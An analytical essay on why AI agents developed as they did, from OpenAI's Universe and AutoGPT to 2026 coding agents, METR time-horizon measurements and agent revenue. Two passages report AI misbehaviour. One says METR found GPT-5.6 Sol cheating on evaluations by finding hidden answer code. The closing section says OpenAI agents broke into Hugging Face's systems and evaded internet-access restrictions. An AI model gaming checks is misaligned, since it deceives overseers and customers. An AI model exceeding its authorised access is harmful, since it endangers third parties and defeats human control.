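In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, and capped the first investors' profits at 100 times what they put in. In May Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no plans to earn revenue. He had made investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to make them a return. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July on more definite terms. OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud computing service and to make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling some of the technology it developed along the way.

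A 100-fold return is an economic motive, even if the business plan was a joke. But Altman's answer doesn't count as a documented expectation, because it names no use, buyer or date. Microsoft's agreement is stronger evidence because it named a way to sell the technology, though it covered anything OpenAI produced, not just agents.

### An agent for the whole computer

OpenAI's most ambitious early attempt at a useful agent was a platform called Universe. *Universe* (2016) describes how an agent would see the pixels on a screen and control a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it could use any program a person could, without special access to the program's code. The first release included about a thousand environments, mostly browser games, along with 80 small web tasks such as clicking a particular button or replying to a message in a simulated e-mail program. In a more realistic test, the agent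 received the details of a flight and had to search for it on recorded copies of travel websites.

In his newsletter *Import AI*, OpenAI employee Clark (2016) expected environments and computing power to replace fixed datasets as AI's "new strategic battleground". OpenAI hoped agents would eventually manage people's e-mail and calendars or do paid online tasks, but it acknowledged that mastering Universe as a whole was "far outside the reach of current techniques".

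The agents did well where points came quickly. After an hour of training, one scored +17 at a very fast version of *Pong*, on a scale from −21 to +21, while people scored −11. Office work was much harder to learn this way. Suppose booking a flight takes ten correct actions in a row, with 20 possible actions at each step. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. At one attempt per second, that would take over 300,000 years on average. Until it succeeded, the agent would have no reward to learn from.

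Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web tasks, called the whole period of training agents on games "a misstep" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence, and had wanted something more like an accountant that worked in the real digital world. But he thought his own project had also come "way too early", because an agent hitting keys at random gets too little reward to learn. In his view, the agent first needed a language model to give it some understanding of what was on the screen.

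Evidence from 2016 supports Karpathy's technical point, even if he remembers his doubts as stronger than they were, as people often do. OpenAI reported that random exploration failed on some web tasks, but that its agents could solve them if they first copied recordings of people. A language model similarly learns from people, on a far larger scale, when it learns to continue text they have written. If such a model gives an agent a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each of the ten steps, the agent will book the flight about 35% of the time. That is still too unreliable for most buyers, but the agent succeeds often enough to learn from its results.

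### Did OpenAI give up on agents or postpone them?

OpenAI developed its language models alongside its game-playing agents, and some of the same people worked on both. Alec Radford and Tom Brown, for example, both helped add environments to Universe. In 2017 Radford trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that it had learned to tell praise from complaint. He and colleagues released the first GPT model in June 2018, and Brown was lead author of the GPT-3 paper in 2020.

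In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its first commercial product. A customer sent text, and the model returned a likely continuation. Programmers could use this to draft messages, summarise documents or answer questions, but GPT-3 couldn't act unless they connected it to something else. Later that year OpenAI closed its robotics team. In 2019 the team had trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, but the hand solved only 60% of moderately difficult scrambles and 20% of the hardest ones.

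One interpretation is that tools were easier to sell than agents, and OpenAI built what it could sell, as the economic explanation predicts. OpenAI had worked on games and robots for years, but the first thing it could sell was a text predictor, which needed a person to judge and use what it wrote. A customer could easily throw away a bad paragraph, but would get little use from a robot hand that dropped the cube. OpenAI also needed the money, and when it launched the product, it explained that commercial sales would help pay for its research.

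The other interpretation is that OpenAI postponed agents until it had something better to build them on. Its 2016 goals had included an agent that understood language, so language models may not have been a change of direction. In its 2018 charter, it defined its aim as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When it confirmed the closure of the robotics team, OpenAI said that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, had brought faster progress. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. OpenAI therefore kept using reinforcement learning, but to make better tools.

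Judging by the order of events, postponement probably explains the change in research better than the market does. Radford's first results came two years before Microsoft invested and three years before OpenAI had a product, so customers can't have prompted them. But the market better explains what OpenAI sold, and it may also have influenced which teams survived. OpenAI closed its robotics team only a few months after it began selling GPT-3, when any researchers and computers assigned to robots were unavailable for a technology that people would pay for.

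DeepMind is a useful comparison with OpenAI because it had similar beliefs and a richer owner. The LessWrong reviewer writes that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much it could gain by simply making models larger, and fell behind for a while. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that he had misjudged how much a system could learn from language alone. DeepMind's strong belief that intelligence requires action, backed by Google's money, may have kept it committed to agents for longer than was commercially wise. This is some of the best evidence from this period for the research-culture explanation. But DeepMind also built systems that weren't agents, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins for scientists to use and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize.

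OpenAI returned to an idea very close to Universe with Operator, the web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. Like the agents in Universe, Operator looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, but it is built on a language model. This strongly suggests that OpenAI never lost interest in agents. Research culture may not have been the only reason for the return, though, because by then OpenAI had millions of paying subscribers and good commercial reasons to offer them an agent.

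## Why did AutoGPT and BabyAGI spread before they worked?

By March 2023, anyone with a credit card could use the kind of language model that Karpathy thought OpenAI's early web agents had lacked. At the end of that month, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted BabyAGI, and Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, posted AutoGPT. Both were short programs that repeatedly prompted such a model to choose the next step. They did very little useful work, but AutoGPT became one of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

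### How the loop works

A language model only produces text, so each program was a scaffold, meaning software around a language model that lets it call tools, keep notes and run in a loop. Nakajima's first version had 105 lines of code and three prompts, as he explained on a podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*. It worked like this:

1. The user types in a goal, and the program starts a task list.
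2. The program sends the first task to the model, which writes a response.
3. The program stores the result in a database so that it can find related work later.
4. A second prompt gives the model the result and asks whether it suggests any new tasks.
5. A third prompt asks the model to put the remaining tasks in order, and the program returns to step 2.

Nothing in this loop acts on the outside world. When Nakajima told BabyAGI to start a mobile health company, it wrote about business models, hiring and competitors but contacted nobody. As Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023), other developers soon made versions that could act online. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide for programmers, notes that without tools for this, the program lists tasks but gets no concrete results. The original was therefore closer to a persistent tool than to an agent.

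AutoGPT's loop included a tool call. The model had to choose a command from a fixed list, such as searching Google, summarising a web page or saving a note. The program was supposed to carry out the command and put the result in the model's next prompt.

### One goal, ten replies

One of AutoGPT's early files, *Adds the 3rd message log file to the repository*, is a log of the program trying to increase its net worth by running businesses without help from the user.

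The model searched for simple online businesses and summarised an article that listed 18 of them. It then saved a note that began "18 profitable online business ideas" but contained only five. Next it tried to "evaluate and select ideas", which wasn't one of its commands, so it got an error message. It eventually started a second copy of GPT-4 and told it to choose from the ideas in long-term memory. The second copy chose blogging with affiliate marketing, in which a blogger earns commission when readers buy through a link. The note included affiliate marketing but not blogging, and there is no sign in the log that the second copy received the note.

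The model then tried to "develop and implement" the whole strategy as if that were a single command. After another error message, it had another copy write a ten-point plan, which started with choosing a niche and buying a web address, and it saved the headings. Of its ten replies so far, seven were valid commands, two named commands that didn't exist, and one contained no command. It had produced a plan much like one in any beginner's guide but had not created a blog.

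A person may even have pasted in the search results. In one early version of the code, the search command only printed a message about searching.

The invalid commands did little harm because the model received error messages and tried something else. The thirteen missing ideas were a more serious problem because no error message appeared, and the model carried on as if its note were complete.

Small error rates compound quickly over a long job. If a job requires 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing it is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

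| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real errors aren't independent, because one bad choice at the start can make every later step pointless, however well the agent performs it. But if an agent repairs half its mistakes, a 95% success rate per step becomes 97.5%, and it finishes about 60% of 20-step jobs. AutoGPT's prompt required the model to criticise itself in every reply, but the model mostly reminded itself to keep the business simple, legal and profitable, and never mentioned the missing ideas.

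### What came before March 2023

People had wanted to make language models run by themselves since GPT-3. By one later account, someone connected GPT-3 to a command line and tried this within weeks of its release in June 2020.

OpenAI researchers published WebGPT in December 2021. They trained GPT-3 to search the web, follow links and collect quotations through a text-only browser, using human demonstrations first and then people's preferences between answers. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. WebGPT could already do part of the literature review in Chan and colleagues' example, but it was still a tool that gave the user an answer to read, and its browsing served to improve that answer.

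In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. They tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to buy a product matching a description. The model succeeded 40% of the time with ReAct and 30% when it acted without writing thoughts first, while expert humans succeeded about 60% of the time. AutoGPT's replies, each with a command and a set of "thoughts", follow a similar pattern, though Richards may have arrived at it independently.

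Investors also funded agents early. Adept, a start-up whose founders included former OpenAI and Google researchers, planned to sell a model that would operate ordinary office software for its users. It announced $65 million in funding in April 2022 and another $350 million in March 2023, before either BabyAGI or AutoGPT was public. This fits the economic explanation well, because Adept had a use and a type of buyer in mind. But it didn't become a large business. Amazon hired its co-founders and licensed its technology in June 2024, and Adept explained that raising money to keep building its own models would have taken too much of its attention.

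Kahn thought that free programs like BabyAGI might threaten companies like Adept. Oren Etzioni, who had helped build the softbot thirty years earlier, said in Kahn's article that agents based on GPT could be much more powerful than language models alone and might be hard to control, but that the most immediate danger was a large bill from OpenAI.

### Who built them, and why?

Both programs appeared just after an internet stunt. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, a designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall gave the model a budget of $100 and told it to make as much money as it legally could. He promised to follow all its instructions, according to Entrepreneur (2023). Other people tried the same thing, and the experiment became known as HustleGPT. Mollman (2023) reported on 19 March that Fall's Twitter following had grown from fewer than 4,000 to more than 96,000 in a few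 weeks.

Nakajima noticed that the people doing HustleGPT were only following ChatGPT's instructions, wondered whether he could remove them from the process, and decided to spend a weekend building an automatic start-up founder. He later remembered this as happening before GPT-4 came out, but he is probably wrong, because HustleGPT began with GPT-4. He based the loop on his own working day, in which he works down a task list, adds to it and occasionally reorders it.

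The video Nakajima posted soon had a million views. A friend named the program BabyAGI. Nakajima then told it to make as many paper clips as possible, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that ruins the world pursuing that goal. BabyAGI began by proposing safety protocols, and Yudkowsky shared the result.

Nakajima told Cognitive Revolution that the time he saved wouldn't justify the hours he spent building such things, but that he also did it for enjoyment, learning and "deal flow", meaning start-ups approaching him as an investor. When he had posted earlier experiments with no-code software and digital collectibles, founders in those fields had contacted him. He talked to investors about turning BabyAGI into a company but didn't want to run one alongside his fund. Within about a week, dozens of small teams were building on his code, and he preferred to invest in several of them.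 In January 2025 his firm, Untapped Capital, announced a fund for agent start-ups. So he hoped to profit from the attention BabyAGI brought him rather than from selling it.

AutoGPT's early files mention money much more directly. On 16 March, Richards saved the first version of its instructions under his username, Torantulino's *Initial prompt* (2023). The instructions describe an AI that runs businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth", starting with $100. Fall had posted his $100 challenge the day before, so Richards may well have copied the idea, though the file doesn't mention Fall. An early version of the code also lists growing a Twitter account as one of the program's goals.

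Richards gave a different reason in an interview that Fast Company quotes. He had wanted an agent to send him AI news every day, and found that language models struggled with long-term planning. Both accounts could be true, but the files written at the time contain nothing about a news service.

Richards also probably didn't expect the program to make money. Its early description, *Auto-GPT*, calls it "just an experiment", warns that it may do badly in real business situations, and asks users to share their results if it does well. The same page asks for donations because a day of development could cost $20 in OpenAI fees. A later version of *Auto-GPT*, under the name of Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, no longer mentions businesses and says the program will pursue "whatever goal you set". Richards seems to have chosen making money as a goal mainly because it made a good demonstration.

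By default, AutoGPT also paused after every action until the user typed "NEXT COMMAND". Users could turn this pause off, but the instructions advised against it. AutoGPT was therefore an agent, as defined here, only when users turned the pause off.

Neither man was an AI researcher. Richards's company applied video-game techniques to other industries, and Nakajima said he had never become a developer and still didn't know how to use Git, the standard program for managing code. There is no sign that the definition of an agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook prompted their work, though either of them may have read it. Nakajima described AI as partly an attempt to map human thinking onto software, which is closer to the textbook's "cognitive modelling" than to its rational agent.

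This counts against a strict version of the research-culture explanation, which requires builders to have learned the definition, but it counts less against a looser version. The name BabyAGI and the paper-clip joke both came from people who had spent years discussing goal-seeking machines, and the model came from a laboratory that had wanted to build autonomous systems since its Universe project. Hobbyists could have absorbed the idea of an agent without reading a textbook.

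### How well did agents work?

A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI soon after their release and couldn't find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Two benchmarks measured the problem later that year.

WebArena, which Shuyan Zhou and colleagues published in July 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for managing code. An agent might have to find an old order or change a product's price. GAIA, which Grégoire Mialon and colleagues published that November, has 466 questions with short, definite answers that usually require searching the web, reading files or doing calculations.

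| Benchmark | People | Best result in the original paper | A later result from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 78% | 14% | 58% (January 2025) |
| GAIA | 92% | 15% | 67% (February 2025) |

The best GAIA result in 2023 came from GPT-4 with plugins that people had chosen for each question. AutoGPT, running on GPT-4, correctly answered about 14% of the easiest questions, which take a person fewer than about five steps, 0.4% of the middle group, and none of the hardest. People's scores fell only from 94% on the easiest group to 87% on the hardest. Errors accumulating over several steps would produce this pattern, although the harder questions may also have harder steps.

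By the end of 2025, other developers had beaten both of OpenAI's later scores, so these benchmarks no longer separate people from agents as clearly. GAIA's developers also published the answers to some of its questions, which makes high scores on those harder to trust.

In 2023, though, agents were far too unreliable to work unsupervised. A user could approve every step, as AutoGPT's instructions recommended, but then had to watch a program that might spend money without making progress. Meanwhile, OpenAI was adding some of the same abilities to ChatGPT. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, said later in 2023 that the only agent that had really worked for him was ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs programs to analyse data and tries again when they fail.

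Nakajima did find a use for this kind of program. Before a call with a large company, he had it research each business unit and suggest three ways to use language models there. A company with seven units gave him 21 ideas, of which he needed only three to five good ones. If the program missed a unit, he could think of something himself. He advised other people to start with jobs they would like to do but never have time for, since replacing a competent person with worse AI made no sense. This is close to what Shahidi and colleagues expect of agents. But the program only gave Nakajima suggestions, and he still had to act on them himself, as he would with any tool. He also often ran someone else's version because his own wasn't very stable.

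### Cheap to try, easy to admire

A speaker introducing AutoGPT's developers at a conference claimed that no project had ever reached 100,000 GitHub stars faster. A star is a public bookmark. AutoGPT later had more than 157,000 stars, according to OpenUK's *Toran Bruce Richards*, and about 186,900 in August 2026, according to AI Engineer. BabyAGI has about 22,000, according to SourcePulse's *babyagi*. Stars measure attention well but usage poorly, because people can award one without running the program and seldom take it back when they lose interest.

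Attention probably explains most of the spread. Fall's followers had just shown what a clever use of GPT-4 could do for someone's reputation, and a video of a program setting itself tasks is impressive whether or not the tasks get done. Curiosity better explains why people built and modified the programs. Nakajima, for example, had already completed about 70 small AI projects. Expected profit mattered too, but more to the investors who came afterwards. Redpoint's *AutoGPT* says the venture firm backed AutoGPT's first funding round in 2023, and AI Engineer gives a reported total of $12 million raised that year. Even so, Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* said autonomous agents might be a lasting change or just one of many passing approaches.

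Fewer people would have tried agents if doing so had been expensive. DeepMind needed researchers and a great deal of computing power to train an agent for *StarCraft II*, but in 2023 a hobbyist could download the code for AutoGPT or BabyAGI and pay OpenAI a few dollars to use its model. OpenAI had already paid for the expensive part, which was training the model. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI was selling it mainly for answering questions and producing text, so most of the money behind this wave of agents came from the market for tools. Barak's account of a powerful predictor that developers can cheaply convert into an agent fits these events well, except that the conversion didn't yet produce a good agent.

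The low cost of running AutoGPT and BabyAGI makes both explanations harder to test. Someone might spend $20 running AutoGPT for a day because a 1 in 500 chance of earning $10,000 would justify it, or just to have an enjoyable afternoon. A large investment is at least evidence that somebody took the prospect of earning money seriously, but people will spend $20 for almost any reason. Knowing who paid therefore does little to explain why thousands of people tried them, and the lack of paying customers is only weak evidence for the research culture explanation.

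The choices builders made once they had to commit time or money are more informative. AutoGPT's company moved to a platform where users assemble workflows from blocks, which can include ordinary automation and fixed conditions as well as AI. It charges for a hosted version and kept the original agent as AutoGPT Classic. Nakajima saw something similar among the start-ups he followed, where those with revenue had mostly begun with one type of customer and one type of problem. He kept working on a general agent, and said he could because he had "the luxury of not needing to monetize BabyAGI".

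## What changed when agents began to sell, from 2024 to 2026?

Coding was the first job for which many customers paid for agents. Automated tests catch many of an agent's mistakes, and a developer can discard a bad change before it does any harm, so an agent doesn't have to be highly reliable to be useful for coding.

The start-up Cognition announced a coding agent, Devin, in March 2024. That October, Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in February, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex in May.

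| | Software task a leading model completes half the time | Products | Revenue from agents | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | From 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 40 minutes (o1, December) | Devin, Claude's computer use | Little | Cognition reportedly raises $175 million |
| 2025 | About 3 hours in August and 5 in November | Operator, Claude Code, Codex | Claude Code reaches $1 billion a year | Large funding rounds for OpenAI and Anthropic |
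| January–June 2026 | 12 hours in February, then too long to measure well | New models for existing agents | Claude Code passes $2.5 billion a year | Anthropic's total funding reaches $141 billion |
| July–November 2026 | About a work week, according to press reports | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | No separate figures | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public |

By April 2024, when the best models could manage only software tasks that took a person a few minutes, investors were already backing agents. That month, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, DeepMind's first big backer, led a reported funding round that valued Cognition at $2 billion. OpenAI also had plans for agents before it had one to sell. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 report that it had divided AI development into five stages, the third being systems that could act for a user for several days.

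Sales of agents can't have prompted these decisions, though hopes of future sales may have. Substantial revenue came last, after models could do about an hour's work. The economic explanation predicts this order when investors are betting on future reliability.

### What METR's horizons measure

The task lengths in the table come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the task is rather than how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

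To find the horizon, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

These are results for three models on METR's original set of tasks, from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*:

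| Model (2025) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

The 50% horizon tripled in seven months, but the 80% horizon rose by only about a third. A buyer who needed an agent to succeed four times out of five would have noticed little improvement. METR considers the two trends very similar over a longer period. But on the same curve, Opus 4.5's horizon for 90% success is about seven minutes.

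If Opus 4.5 had the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual figure was 27 minutes, so the model must have failed at many fairly short tasks. METR found something similar with GPT-5. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who learns which tasks an agent reliably completes can get much better results than the average suggests. That may be why coding agents sold so well in 2025 despite their modest 80% horizons.

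The horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to about three hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, METR estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of where its limits were. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

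Statisticians and bloggers have checked METR's work in other ways. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. The jump from GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes to o1's 40 minutes may therefore have required less progress than the next tenfold increase. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) concluded that individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

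The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for buyers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that all the tasks are scored automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. In the formula for the reliability threshold, that amounts to leaving out most of the damage from a failure. Horizons can also be much shorter for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and similar reasoning tasks. This is probably one reason coding agents found a market before Operator did.

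In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits The Information with the main results: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only about a one in five chance of exceeding 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why she soon thought her forecasts were too low.

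The models did much worse when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Learning from results a computer can check

The main technical change after 2023 was that developers began to train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. For coding, they can take a program with a known bug and a set of tests that will pass once the bug is fixed. The model makes several attempts to fix it, reading and editing files and running commands. A computer then runs the tests and scores each attempt 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

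If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. A common training method compares each attempt with that average. It makes the choices in the two successes, which scored 0.75 above average, more likely, and the choices in the six failures, which scored 0.25 below, somewhat less likely. Developers repeat this over many tasks. If all eight attempts fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing. OpenAI's Universe agents, which had no language model to start from, had this problem.

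OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model trained this way, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of the method in January 2025. Reinforcement learning alone raised its model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.6% to 71%.

This sped up progress but did not produce a sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell far short. He estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 in 2024 and every 135 in 2025.

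The method also rewards agents for passing the test, even if they haven't done the job. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such attempts. Customers have the same problem, because an automated check is much less useful if the agent can get around it.

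Many of the people and methods came from the earlier work on games and robots. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had worked on OpenAI Five, helped lead the development of o1, as did Jerry Tworek, who had worked on the robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. DeepSeek's method is a simplified version of the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five. Ioannis Antonoglou, who helped build DeepMind's Atari system and AlphaGo, co-founded Reflection AI, a start-up that set out to automate coding.

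This is good evidence that research culture helped supply the agents that companies now sell, because laboratories had supported these people and methods when game-playing agents had no customers. But Claude Code began as an experiment by Boris Cherny, an engineer who had come from Meta, in connecting Claude to his computer's command line. It spread among his colleagues because they found it useful. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and had no game-playing programme to inherit.

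### How much of the revenue comes from agents?

Anthropic has published the clearest revenue figures for a single agent. It announced that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release. By February 2026 the rate was above $2.5 billion, or about 18% of the company's $14 billion.

That share probably understates how much agents earn for Anthropic, because other companies pay to run their own agents on its models. One of them, the coding company Cursor, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, since Cursor paid part of its revenue to model suppliers such as Anthropic. Cursor also began as a tool that suggested the next few lines of code, not as an agent.

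Figures for the whole company are more reliable but less specific. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of its first public share sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports these revenues from it:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue from all products |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion |

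The second quarter of 2026 accounted for $11.56 billion of this and brought an operating profit of $974 million, the first in the six quarters the filing covers, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi cites Bloomberg for a third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, which isn't in the filing.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, so revenue falls if they stop running the models. By September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This growth is much stronger evidence of demand than the partnerships General Magic signed in the 1990s. But the figure doesn't separate spending on agents from spending on chat, and five customers provided about a quarter of the revenue. If any of those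 customers are start-ups selling agents at a loss, their investors are indirectly funding part of Anthropic's revenue.

Investment is growing on a much larger scale than sales. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of it. According to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express, its agreements for computing power, chips and data centres could cost up to $807 billion over the next decade, though some are conditional. That is about 23 times its revenue in the year to September 2026, so its investors are relying on far more demand than customers have shown so far.

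### How far do people delegate?

By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs a command, so it is fully an agent only when a user lets it continue without approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

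Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which still requires their attention.

Half of Claude Code's unattended turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If that is right, users' trust and habits limited delegation, as did the models' reliability. Anthropic would like customers to delegate more, but its records of what they did are better evidence than a survey of their intentions.

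Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports cover a wider range of uses. From the start of 2025 to that August, the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39%. The trend wasn't steady, and by November people were working through tasks with Claude more often than delegating them, by 52% to 45% of conversations. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude delegated more, and 77% of their use followed a pattern of automation. Many of these users asked for a document or an answer, which they then had to act on themselves.

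AI laboratories also use their own agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. That month, agents succeeded on their own at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded most often at monitoring training runs (79%) and least often at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%).

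OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, they said they would give up 40% of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that in another survey, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer assisted by a model from 2024. Both surveys asked hypothetical questions, and the researchers don't personally pay for the agents. The answers still suggest that an agent can be very valuable to an expert who knows when to use it, even though it fails at more than half of its longer tasks.

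### Are firms adopting agents before they profit from them?

Companies elsewhere report smaller gains from their agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The firms may have been right to start early, since a new technology can take years to affect profits. Shahidi and colleagues expect businesses to begin by adding agents to existing processes, without changing who makes the decisions, and to redesign the processes only later. The survey is equally consistent with this explanation and with managers copying their competitors.

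Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Amdahl's law is a likely explanation for the gap between coding and releases, since somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix problems between the parts. The downloads are harder to explain that way, but they may have lagged because few people wanted some of the additional software.

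METR has also tried to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the two produce an equal improvement and above which people are cheaper. METR tested six models on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best agents were good value for small gains but poor value for a larger research budget. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

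Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks seriously exaggerate what agents can do in real workplaces. OpenAI's figures partly support him. Its agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on research tasks of two to four hours, while on METR's tasks the best models had reached a work week, more than ten times as long. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and may have chosen differently in March and October. But a customer who budgets for agents based on METR's chart is likely to be disappointed.

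Many large companies probably took up agent projects because laboratories decided to build agents and then persuaded companies to buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic started building agents before there was much revenue, and McKinsey's results show adoption growing faster than reported benefits. This explanation is less convincing for coding, where customers pay by use, can see whether a program works, and have kept increasing their spending. Even for coding, Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results don't show how much of that spending produces anything of value to the software's users.

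### What happened when OpenAI paused?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. In September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

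The pause is a useful test because OpenAI had strong safety and commercial reasons, the first to stop and the second to continue. If competition makes agents hard to give up, we would expect OpenAI to resume quickly or lose customers to its rivals.

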